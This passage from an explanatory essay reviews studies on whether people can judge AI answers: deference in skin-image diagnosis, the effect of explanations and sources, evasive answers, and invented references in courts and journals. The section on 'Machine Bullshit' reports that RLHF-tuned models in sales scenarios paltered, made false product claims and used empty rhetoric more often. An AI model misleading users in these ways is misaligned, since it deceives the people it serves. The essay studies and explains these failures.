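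The physicians' accuracy provides less support for the idea that they can tell good explanations from bad. If they could, they should have done better with an explanation than without one, but their accuracy improved by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with verdicts alone. This difference wasn't significant either, so some reports of the study were premature in concluding that clinicians do best without explanations.

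Other studies of clinicians have had more encouraging results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. The effect was positive in 23 and negative in one. Only six studies measured safety, and the effect was positive in two and negative in two. The review also describes a study in which clinicians often misjudged how well they understood the AI's output. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, which is useful only when the AI is reliable.

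### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues tested whether any protection that experts have depends on forming their own view before they read the AI's. Some participants judged each image alone, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered the image with that answer hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, for both lay users and physicians.

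The order seemed to affect deference more. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among lay users, it was about 8 points higher on average across the four kinds of display.

Neither increase was statistically significant. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and experience, the 19-point increase shrank to 12.1 points (p = 0.150). The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and display, or about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is three or four people. For physicians who saw a bare verdict, the order made almost no difference after adjustment. These results also rely on the same flawed definition of deference.

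Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Writing down an answer first may still help experts, like the pathologists described earlier. It would probably help a lay user who can only guess much less.

### Explanations and sources for factual questions

A doctor may know more than a patient about skin disease but just as little about the water content of human lungs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied questions of the second kind. In the study, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of its answers were wrong. Each response included an explanation,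 three links to sources, both or neither.

The questions came from children's books of surprising facts. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so most participants couldn't rely on what they knew. The rejection rates in the table are calculated from the published results, and d′ is calculated from those rates.

| Theta's answer came with | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
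|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| An explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Without explanations or sources, participants rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones, so d′ was negative. The correct answers were surprising, and the wrong ones sounded more likely. Adding an explanation reduced rejections of both. The reduction looks larger for correct answers, which is why d′ rose slightly, but Kim and colleagues don't report the difference between the two reductions as significant.

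Sources worked better than explanations. They led participants to reject more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, and the two effects differed significantly (p = 0.002). But when an explanation accompanied the sources, participants rejected only 23.1% of wrong answers, hardly more than when they saw neither.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included explanations but no sources, wrong answers scored 5.51 and correct answers 5.52, so the explanations were about equally convincing whether or not the answer was correct. Similarly, longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues increased belief without improving judgement.

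Explanations also made people less likely to have follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. Some of the questions that went unasked might have exposed the error.

Even the sources protected few people, partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every link a chatbot provides.

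Asking for more explanation may not help much either. In a smaller study reported in the same paper, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT and then tried again using prompts such as "Explain step by step". In 47 such attempts, only three answers changed from wrong to right. Participants became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

Nine of the 16 people mistook at least some of ChatGPT's explanations for reasonably faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, though several people who knew more about language models objected to this idea. An explanation can support an answer without describing the process behind it. In an extreme case, GPT-4V gave reasons for the skin diagnoses even though a different system had made them. Lay users who believe an explanation shows the model's actual reasoning may give it too much weight.

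### Contradictions a lay reader can spot

Noticing that an explanation contradicts itself seems to require no knowledge of the subject. The reader can tell that part of the explanation must be false without knowing which part. In the smaller study, for example, ChatGPT told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice.

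Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

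Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanations were consistent, but with only 69.7% when the explanations contradicted themselves, a significant difference (p = 0.002). Several participants said they had noticed the conflict between the Brazilian figures. People without specialist knowledge can therefore use contradictions to catch some wrong answers.

Participants still agreed about 70% of the time with answers that their own explanations disproved. They agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation but did little more. The Moses illusion may be part of the reason, since people who read for a rough fit can overlook a number that doesn't belong.

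The contradictions also occurred by chance in ChatGPT's explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the same explanation with and without a contradiction, so the three answers with contradictions may have been less believable than the other nine for some other reason. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't measure how often readers would wrongly reject a correct answer because of one. A reader who noticed every contradiction would still have caught only three of the 12 wrong answers this way, because the other nine had consistent explanations.

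Contradictions are harder to spot in specialist subjects. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to see the contradictions in their study because the responses were under 180 words and used no specialist knowledge. They warn that contradictions may have little or no effect in long or technical answers. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Clearance of linezolid is largely non-renal. Patients in kidney failure cannot eliminate the drug, so halve the dose." The first sentence means that the body removes most of the drug without the kidneys, which contradicts the second. A pharmacist would see the conflict at once, and so might a vet who would have believed the dose advice if it had come without the explanation. A lay user who doesn't know what "non-renal clearance" means would see two technical sentences that appear to support each other.

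Lay users can also see contradictions where there are none. Someone who knows little about drugs could reasonably think it makes no sense to leave the linezolid dose unchanged while breakdown products build up in the body, and so reject the correct advice.

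## Answers that avoid the question

Advice to weigh the severity of the infection and monitor closely contains no false statement, so checking facts doesn't expose it as an evasion. To catch this kind of evasion, a reader has to pay enough attention to keep the question in mind and also know what a full answer would contain, which often takes expertise.

An evasion can also be specific. A doctor might ask how large a dose of linezolid to give a dialysis patient and be told, "Give linezolid after dialysis, because dialysis removes part of the dose." This is accurate and useful, but it answers a question about timing. A busy doctor might feel informed and move on.

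### When listeners notice a dodge

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) examines this kind of substitution in politics. In its first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute mock debate. All of them heard one speaker give the same answer about universal health care, but some heard the moderator ask him about health care and others heard a question about illegal drug use. Afterwards, viewers picked the moderator's question from a list of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% picked correctly when the question was about health care, but only 39% did when it was about drugs.

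Viewers told to think about whether they liked the speakers did no better, with 25% remembering that the question was about drugs. Among those told to watch for whether the speakers answered the question, 69% remembered. Rogers and Norton suggest that people normally focus on forming an impression of the speaker, which leaves less attention for checking whether the answer is relevant.

The dodge worked less well when the answer was further from the question. In a second experiment, 70% of listeners remembered a question about the War on Terror, compared with 54% for one about drugs. They also liked and trusted the speaker less after the more obvious dodge. Fluency mattered too, and chatbots are fluent whether or not they answer the question. In a third experiment, listeners rated a speaker who answered the right question with pauses and "um"s lower than one who fluently answered the wrong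 one.

In the last experiment, some viewers saw the text of the question on the screen throughout the answer. Among those who watched the dodge, 88% of viewers who saw the text remembered the question, compared with 39% of those who didn't. The text greatly improved memory of the question, and Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if people remembered the question. But a question that stays on the screen is easy to remember even for someone who doesn't notice that the speaker ignored it. In the second experiment, listeners who remembered the drug question rated the speaker about the same as those who had forgotten it, so they either hadn't noticed the dodge or didn't mind it.

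Chatbot users are better placed than a debate audience to notice when an answer avoids the question, because they wrote the question and it usually stays on the page above the answer. Reading also seems to help. When Rogers and Norton gave people the health care answer as text, 94% could tell which question it fitted. But everyone knows that health care and illegal drugs are different topics. A lay user who asks about the dose of a drug may not realise that an explanation of how the body clears it doesn't answer the question.

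Fradera (2017) reports in *Politicians* that David Clementson, a communication researcher, showed a staged interview to 200 students and 200 older Americans. An actor playing a politician either answered every question or avoided one by changing the subject or saying "no comment". Viewers trusted the politician less after either kind of dodge. Supporters of both main parties were better than unaffiliated viewers at spotting the change of subject, although strong Republicans were less likely to notice a refusal to answer. Clementson thinks distrust of a speaker also makes people quicker to see a dodge.

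People also see dodges that aren't there. Clementson found 51 accusations of dodging in US presidential debates between 1996 and 2012. According to Scientific American, the accused candidate had gone off topic in only a third of these cases, and even then had mentioned the topic of the question. The accusers were political rivals, so this doesn't show how often an impartial listener would be wrong. But a chatbot user hoping for a simple "yes" might mistake an accurate "it depends" for a dodge.

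### Four kinds of misleading answer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, divide misleading model output into four main kinds. The linezolid examples below are made up.

| Kind | Definition | Example | What a reader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text without substance | "Thoughtful dosing is the cornerstone of patient-centred care." | Attention to the question |
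| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers or unnamed authorities in place of a firm statement | "Some experts believe an adjustment may help certain patients." | Attention, and knowledge of whether experts disagree |
| Paltering | True statements selected so that they mislead | "Breakdown products of linezolid build up in kidney failure." | Knowledge that standard advice is still to leave the dose unchanged |
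| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | "A reduced dose works just as well in these patients." | Knowledge of the subject, or a search |

An unverified claim does answer the question, and if it is false it is a fabrication. The other three can all be evasions.

To measure how often models produce each kind, Liang and colleagues wrote 2,400 scenarios in which a model played one of 100 assistant roles. In one scenario, the model had to sell a used car whose engine misfired. They also used 1,200 online shopping scenarios in which the model had information about the products' features but the customer saw only the prices. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the answers.

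They then compared two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model towards answers that evaluators rate highly. When the product information didn't mention the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before this training and in 84.5% afterwards. In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. In the 2,400 role-playing scenarios, the increases were much smaller, between 7.9% and 9.9%.

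The training didn't seem to make the model more confused about the products. Liang and colleagues measured this with a "Bullshit Index":

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement when asked directly and whether it asserts the statement to the customer. The index is near 0 if assertions follow the model's own probabilities (or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would) and near 1 if the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after the training. The model still had much of the relevant information, but its answers depended less on that information.

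In this experiment, paltering did the most damage to customers' choices after the training, nearly twice as much as before, and customers could hardly recognise it without knowing what the model had left out. Empty rhetoric, which takes the least knowledge to spot, had no meaningful effect on their choices. An empty answer about a drug could do more harm if a doctor mistook it for permission to go ahead.

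These frequencies may not apply when people ask current models ordinary questions. The Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, and many of the scenarios gave the assistant a reason to mislead, such as a product to sell.

People also disagreed about which answers were misleading. Liang and colleagues had 1,200 participants judge 30 answers, with ten people deciding whether each answer contained a given kind of misleading language. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The participants saw the conversation but not the assistant's private information, so they often couldn't have known what a paltering answer omitted. Weasel words are visible in the text, but readers may disagree about whether a hedge is evasive or properly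 cautious.

The AI judge matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind. Another 300 people who read the judge's reasoning agreed with it 89% to 96% of the time, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced these readers.

### Whether experts notice what is missing

There is little direct evidence on whether expertise helps people catch evasions. None of the studies described here showed the same evasive model answers to domain experts, experts in adjacent fields and lay users to compare how many each group caught.

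*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* comes closest to testing whether users notice when an answer avoids the question. Ten scientists wrote questions about their own papers and then read a model's answers. All ten noticed incomplete answers without prompting. Only one pointed out unprompted that the model had answered a different question, and two did so when working through a checklist. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received a mostly accurate account of their properties and uses. Another asked about an experiment's results and received its design goals. The study doesn't report how many answers had this fault, so it may have been rare rather than hard to spot.

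In earlier tests by the same researchers, the system sometimes replied that a paper didn't state something that was its main subject. This answer looks like an honest admission of ignorance. The paper's author would notice the error, but someone who hadn't read the paper would have no reason to doubt the answer.

Doctors can miss omissions even in medical text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewing physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions, about the same share as for planted errors. In another study it cites, clinicians with the source document beside them found about half of the omissions.

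Fox and colleagues' own experiments suggest that omissions are easier to catch by checking for each fact than by judging the text as a whole. They had language models compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The best of the models that judged the note as a whole caught 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact, with a false alarm rate of 6.5%. A model told to list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, though it still missed most of the omissions.

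A specialist could catch an answer that avoids the question by listing what it must contain before reading it. For a question about changing a patient's dose of the antibiotic linezolid, the list might include the size of the dose, the time between doses, and the side effects to monitor. A lay user can list only what the question makes obvious, such as whether the dose should change.

### "The evidence is mixed and depends on the patient"

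Suppose a chatbot gives this answer to the linezolid question. A pharmacist who specialises in infections knows that the standard recommendation is clear, but that some uncertainty remains. Patients with kidney failure are more likely to develop a low platelet count while taking linezolid, and specialists still debate whether to measure drug levels in the blood and adjust the dose to prevent this. The chatbot's answer is therefore partly true, but it leaves out the recommendation and doesn't identify what is uncertain.

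The pharmacist can ask the chatbot what the decision depends on. If it mentions platelet counts, drug levels and the length of treatment, it has probably learned something about the debate. If it mentions only the severity of the infection and the patient's overall condition, it may well be bluffing, because those matter for almost any drug. The pharmacist can compare each reply with what specialists disagree about, but can't be certain, since a model can leave out things it has learned. On a settled question, such as whether linezolid cures colds, the pharmacist would know at once that "the evidence is mixed" was false.

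A lay user would see the same sentence whether experts disagreed or the model lacked the answer. Asking what the decision depends on would help less, because they don't know which factors matter. A reply about platelet counts would sound no more convincing to them than one about the invented "renal oxazolidinone index". The original answer might even reassure a vet, who knows the general rule about kidneys and antibiotics.

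Hedges are little help either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, but three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56 (a d′ of about 0.2).

### Follow-up questions that need no expertise

Television interviewers often deal with evasion by asking again. Clayman (2001), in *Answers and Evasions*, describes how this can also make the evasion obvious to the audience. Chatbot users have to do this for themselves, but they don't need to know the subject to ask questions such as these:

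- "Should the dose be lower: yes, no, or does nobody know?" The third option matters, because otherwise the question pushes the model to choose a side even when the field hasn't.
- "Which patients should get a lower dose, and how much lower?" If the answer really depends on the patient, the model should be able to describe two patients who need different treatment.
- "Who disagrees about this, and what does each side recommend?" A real dispute has identifiable sides.
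- "What did you take my question to mean?" In *Wrong with Confidence*, some of the questions lacked information needed to answer them. When models answered these anyway, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap first.

A user can also ask the same question about another drug in a new conversation. Patients with kidney failure need less gentamicin, but the standard advice is to give them the usual dose of linezolid. If the chatbot tells the user to take the infection into account and monitor closely in both cases, its answer doesn't distinguish between drugs that should be dosed differently.

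These suggestions follow from how evasions work, and the studies described here didn't test them. Pressing a model for a definite answer may also lead it to guess, which replaces an evasion with a fabrication. A clear "yes, halve the dose" would show that the first reply had avoided the question, but the new answer would still be wrong. An advantage of asking who disagrees is that the model may name people and studies that even a lay user can look up.

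## Looking claims up: search, citations and fabricated references

A pharmacist may not know from memory that the trial of 212 dialysis patients is invented, but anyone can search for it and find nothing. Searching gives users knowledge they lack, so it should narrow the gap between lay users and experts. But people often don't search, and they can't answer some questions even when they search hard.

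### When a check is worth the effort

Checking takes time, so users have to choose which claims to check. Suppose a user thinks that a claim is false with probability q, and that acting on a false claim would cost L. A check takes effort worth C and exposes a false claim with probability h. Checking pays when

q · h · L > C.

For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour and can look up a court case in two minutes, the cost of checking, C, is $10. In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. If the loss from citing an invented case, L, is $5,000 and a search always exposes such a case, the lawyer should check whenever the chance that a case is invented exceeds 10/5,000, or one in 500. If courts notice only one invented case in ten, the expected fine drops to $500 and the threshold rises to one in 50.

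Models have invented references far more often than that. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the academic references they supplied. If legal citations were even roughly as unreliable, a lawyer who skipped the check to save time must have badly underestimated q.

Expertise also lowers C and raises h. A pharmacist, for example, knows to open linezolid's prescribing information, which part to read and what "non-renal clearance" means. Expertise raises q for particular claims too, whereas a lay user who is generally suspicious of chatbots has roughly the same q for every sentence.

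Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched sixteen academics make these choices. Each spent half an hour on a real task of their own, thinking aloud while using a chatbot they had chosen. They didn't know beforehand that the study was about checking.

The researchers weighed effort against benefit. One doctoral student noticed that a summary named GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, but ignored the error because the difference didn't matter for the task. The same student wanted to verify where a dataset had come from, because the task was to understand the dataset. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this need may never arise.

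Participants' suspicion came largely from what they already knew. They checked parts of summaries when they knew the paper, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One participant met an unfamiliar research method in an answer and said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". A few insisted that unfamiliar topics call for more checking. But if most people behave like the others, they mainly check claims they could have judged anyway and accept the ones they can't.

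Attempts to check also went wrong. A postdoctoral researcher asked a chatbot three times for sources on a new topic and received neatly formatted references that didn't exist. Another rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Some participants searched a source for the chatbot's wording and found nothing because the chatbot had rephrased the passage, which could easily lead a user to mistake a sound claim for a fabrication.

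The study is small, and it doesn't measure how many errors the researchers missed. Thinking aloud also reveals only the decisions people are aware of making, and many decisions not to check are probably too quick to mention.

### How search results and citations affect belief

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, removed the choice of whether to search and tested what search does once people see the results. In the experiment, 560 American adults each rated the accuracy of nine answers to general questions. As in the team's earlier experiment, they used a five-point scale, and the answers were an equal mix of correct answers, minor fabrications and major ones. Some participants saw only the answers. Others also saw the top three Google results for the question. A third group had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

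| Condition | Correct answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied with the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant ran the search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Seeing supplied search results and searching for themselves lowered people's belief in fabrications by about the same amount, but only searching for themselves made them believe correct answers more. The gap in belief between correct answers and minor fabrications grew from 0.32 points without search to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when participants searched. The two kinds of search were equally likely to turn up a correct answer, so better results don't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust evidence that a chatbot supplies for its own answer.

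Minor fabrications still scored about 3.4, above the midpoint of the scale, even though roughly nine in ten search results contained a correct answer. Most of a slightly wrong answer matches the page, so a reader checking for a rough fit may miss the part that doesn't. People who enjoy demanding thought did no better than others on minor fabrications but were more confident in their ratings.

The experiment didn't test whether knowing the subject helps people use search results. It probably does on specialist questions, because readers have to understand the results and decide which to believe. Search also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, which gives developers a commercial reason not to encourage people to search.

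Outside such an experiment, users can see that an answer has citations without checking them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a website ten questions of their own. The website returned short ChatGPT answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, it replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions.

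Participants trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. An invented reference may therefore add much of the credibility a real one would, unless the user checks it.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. This measure was lenient, since the website counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address. In the study of surprising facts described earlier, most participants never clicked a source.

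Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Seeing an irrelevant address could have reduced their trust, but distrust could also have led them to check, and the results fit either explanation. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Glancing at the address may therefore be enough to remove the unearned trust that random citations add, but this comparison rests on a small number of answers.

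Users might check sources more often when a model admits it is unsure. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants checked sources 70% of the time when the chatbot said it wasn't sure and 30% of the time when it didn't, but the pilot had only six participants.

### Questions that search doesn't settle

Some questions are too specialized for users to answer reliably, however hard they search. Rein and colleagues showed this in 2023 with *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in each question's subject answered about 65% correctly. Non-specialists who had, or were studying for, doctorates in other fields scored about 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could use anything on the web except AI assistants.

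Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, the share of questions that the non-specialists could really answer was

(0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 12%,

compared with 53% for the specialists. The writers had designed the questions to resist searching, so these scores understate how useful search is for ordinary questions. But they show that access to the literature doesn't amount to knowing a subject. A chemist may find every page that bears on a question in quantum physics and still not know how to combine them into an answer.

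Models have since overtaken both groups. OpenAI's o1 beat specialists on the test's hardest subset in September 2024, and leading models now get more than 90% of those questions right. A non-specialist whose search contradicts such a model should usually go with the model, according to the earlier rule for deferring. On questions like these, h in the formula above is so low that checking may not be worth the effort even when a mistake would be serious.

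Checking whether a reference exists is much easier. It usually takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the subject, so invented references should be among the easiest bluffs to catch.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The typical case involves a citation to a judgment that does not exist.

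The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which led to the $5,000 fine. The lawyers for a man suing an airline cited at least six nonexistent decisions, with quotations. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) records that the opposing lawyers and the court challenged them. Both had good reason to check, since opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in a filing and a judge has to know whether a precedent exists before relying on it.

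The lawyers who cited the cases used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. The same limit probably made the cases harder to check. When challenged, they submitted apparent copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Users need to check a claim against a source that doesn't share the original error, which rules out asking the same chatbot for more detail.

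Many people now see a model's answer where they expect search results. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Someone who sees a case described at the top of a search page may think they have already looked it up. Specialist tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

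*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, of which 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. Lee cautions that these figures don't show that lay people are more careless, because they aren't error rates. Nobody knows how many people in each group used AI, or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

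Checking is harder for lay people, who are less likely to know where judgments are published or what a real citation looks like, and who often have no colleague to read a draft. Free tools now make it cheaper to look up a case. Hicks describes several from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compare AI output with real court records. But these tools help only people who suspect that a case might not exist.

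The number of new cases in the database has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, though recent decisions may also take time to reach him. He doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in court, saying, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". That may be right for invented cases, given how many documents courts receive, but the database can't confirm it because it doesn't include the invented cases nobody noticed.

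### A book that didn't fit its author

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia delivered a report on the welfare system to the Australian government. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found that some of its references didn't exist. He told the Associated Press that he first noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside Crawford's field. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Deloitte had to refund A$98,000.

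Rudge became suspicious before he looked anything up. He reasoned that he would have heard of the book if it existed, as a specialist might about the linezolid trial, and this inference was reliable because he knew the people and the literature. A consultant or civil servant without that background would have seen a real professor's name and a plausible title. They could have searched for the book as easily as Rudge but had much less reason to, and it isn't known whether anyone at Deloitte tried.

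Invented references often name real researchers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference that gives a real paper's title and venue but lists prominent people in the field, none of whom wrote it. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable real references.

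A famous researcher's name on a fabricated reference probably reassures readers who know the name only slightly. Readers who know the researcher's work well may notice that the paper isn't part of it. The two groups differ in the same way as the vet and the pharmacist facing the "renal oxazolidinone index".

Deloitte isn't the only consultancy with this problem. In June 2026, TechRadar reported that a KPMG report about AI was full of AI hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*).

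### References that passed peer review

Academic reviewers can miss invented references despite being chosen for their knowledge of the field. Ansari describes 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found the references through an automated search of academic databases and the web, and its staff then checked each one by hand.

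Readers could have spotted some of the fabricated references without a search. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another was credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe". These names survived review, which suggests that the reviewers hadn't read the reference lists closely, or at all. Other references were harder to spot. Some had working links to different papers, so a reviewer who clicked and saw a real article might have looked no further. It is safer to check that the title and authors on the page match the reference.

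The evidence doesn't establish Ansari's claim that the fabrications succeeded because every one of them combined several forms of deception. Ansari alone classified the references, and the procedure gave each one both a main fault and a secondary fault, so it isn't surprising that all of them had two. Ansari also didn't ask any reviewers how they had read the references.

A better explanation is that reviewers would have to check many references to find an invented one. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 about 0.27% of the references in PubMed Central, a large archive of medical and biological papers, were invented, or one in 370. At one minute per reference, a reviewer would need about six hours to find one, and missing it would do them little harm. Even at the lowest fabrication rate in the experiments cited earlier, about 20%, an author checking a chatbot's references at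 the same pace would find an invented one about every five minutes.

Authors could therefore check references far more efficiently than later readers, but some evidently don't. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were more common in papers with few authors and in those whose senior author had published little before 2023. On the preprint server arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors with 62.1% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers. Less experienced researchers may know the literature less well and so be less likely to notice an invented reference. They may also use AI more, and a small team has fewer people to spot a mistake.

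Reviewers with the right expertise can still notice an invented reference without searching for it. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in 295 of the 17,842 papers they examined from three leading conferences on language technology. The number rose from 20 papers in 2024 to 275 in 2025. The average paper had about 42 references. Sakai and colleagues think that only reviewers whose expertise closely matches the cited work are likely to notice an invented one, and that checking references outside their expertise by hand is nearly impossible in the time available.

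Software can easily search for every reference, but failing to find one doesn't mean it was invented. Sakai and colleagues first matched titles automatically, which flagged 2,950 papers. Manual checks confirmed an invented reference in only 10% of them, since many of the other mismatches came from errors in reading the PDFs. Among papers with four or more flagged references, the figure was 77%. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would therefore punish mostly innocent authors. Even a confirmed invented reference doesn't prove that the author used AI, because authors sometimes copy references from databases that already contain the mistake.

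Software can also pick up signs in a reference's form that people probably miss. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, trained a program to recognise fabricated references from their text alone. The program achieved an AUC of 0.834 (a d′ of about 1.4) on models whose references hadn't been used in training, which is far better than people do when judging liars by their manner. The main clue was that invented references tend to list fewer authors, but a reader who rejected every paper with one or two authors would throw out a great deal of real research.

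### The fabrications that nobody caught

Court cases, refunds and corrected papers all involve bluffs that somebody noticed. Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so an invented precedent that the judge and both sides accepted wouldn't appear in it. We can learn from the known cases which cues people used to catch a bluff, but not how often people catch one.

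Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by examining references whether or not anyone had complained about them. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to academic databases and Google Scholar. Some real references fail to match because the source is obscure or the software misreads the title, so the researchers measured the failure rate before chatbots became widespread and attributed the later rise to AI. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

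Most of these were spread thinly across papers that otherwise looked normal, and existing safeguards stopped few of them. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. In preprints from another server, bioRxiv, that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Prestigious journals published invented references too, although those in the top tenth had markedly fewer.

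These estimates use data up to August 2025, so they don't contradict the fall that Charlotin has seen in 2026. The trends in courts and academic journals may also differ, because a lawyer who cites an invented case faces an opponent with a reason to expose it, while a paper's author usually doesn't.

Fabricated references that go uncaught also make later checks less reliable. Once a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar can list that work as if it existed. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an earlier preprint that contained the same invented reference. A model may have learned the reference, or an author may have copied it. A user who searches for such a title will find it and may conclude that the paper exists, so trying to open the paper itself is a safer check.

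Even the audit by Zhao and colleagues checked only for titles that don't exist. It would miss a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support, which they consider more common and harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot justifies halving the linezolid dose by citing a real study that found a build-up of breakdown products in dialysis patients. The link works, the authors are real, and the abstract is about linezolid and kidney failure. A lay user who opens it may come away more convinced. A pharmacist would see that the study doesn't show that a lower dose is better, but only after reading it, which takes much longer than confirming that it exists.

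## Judging the model when one cannot judge the claim

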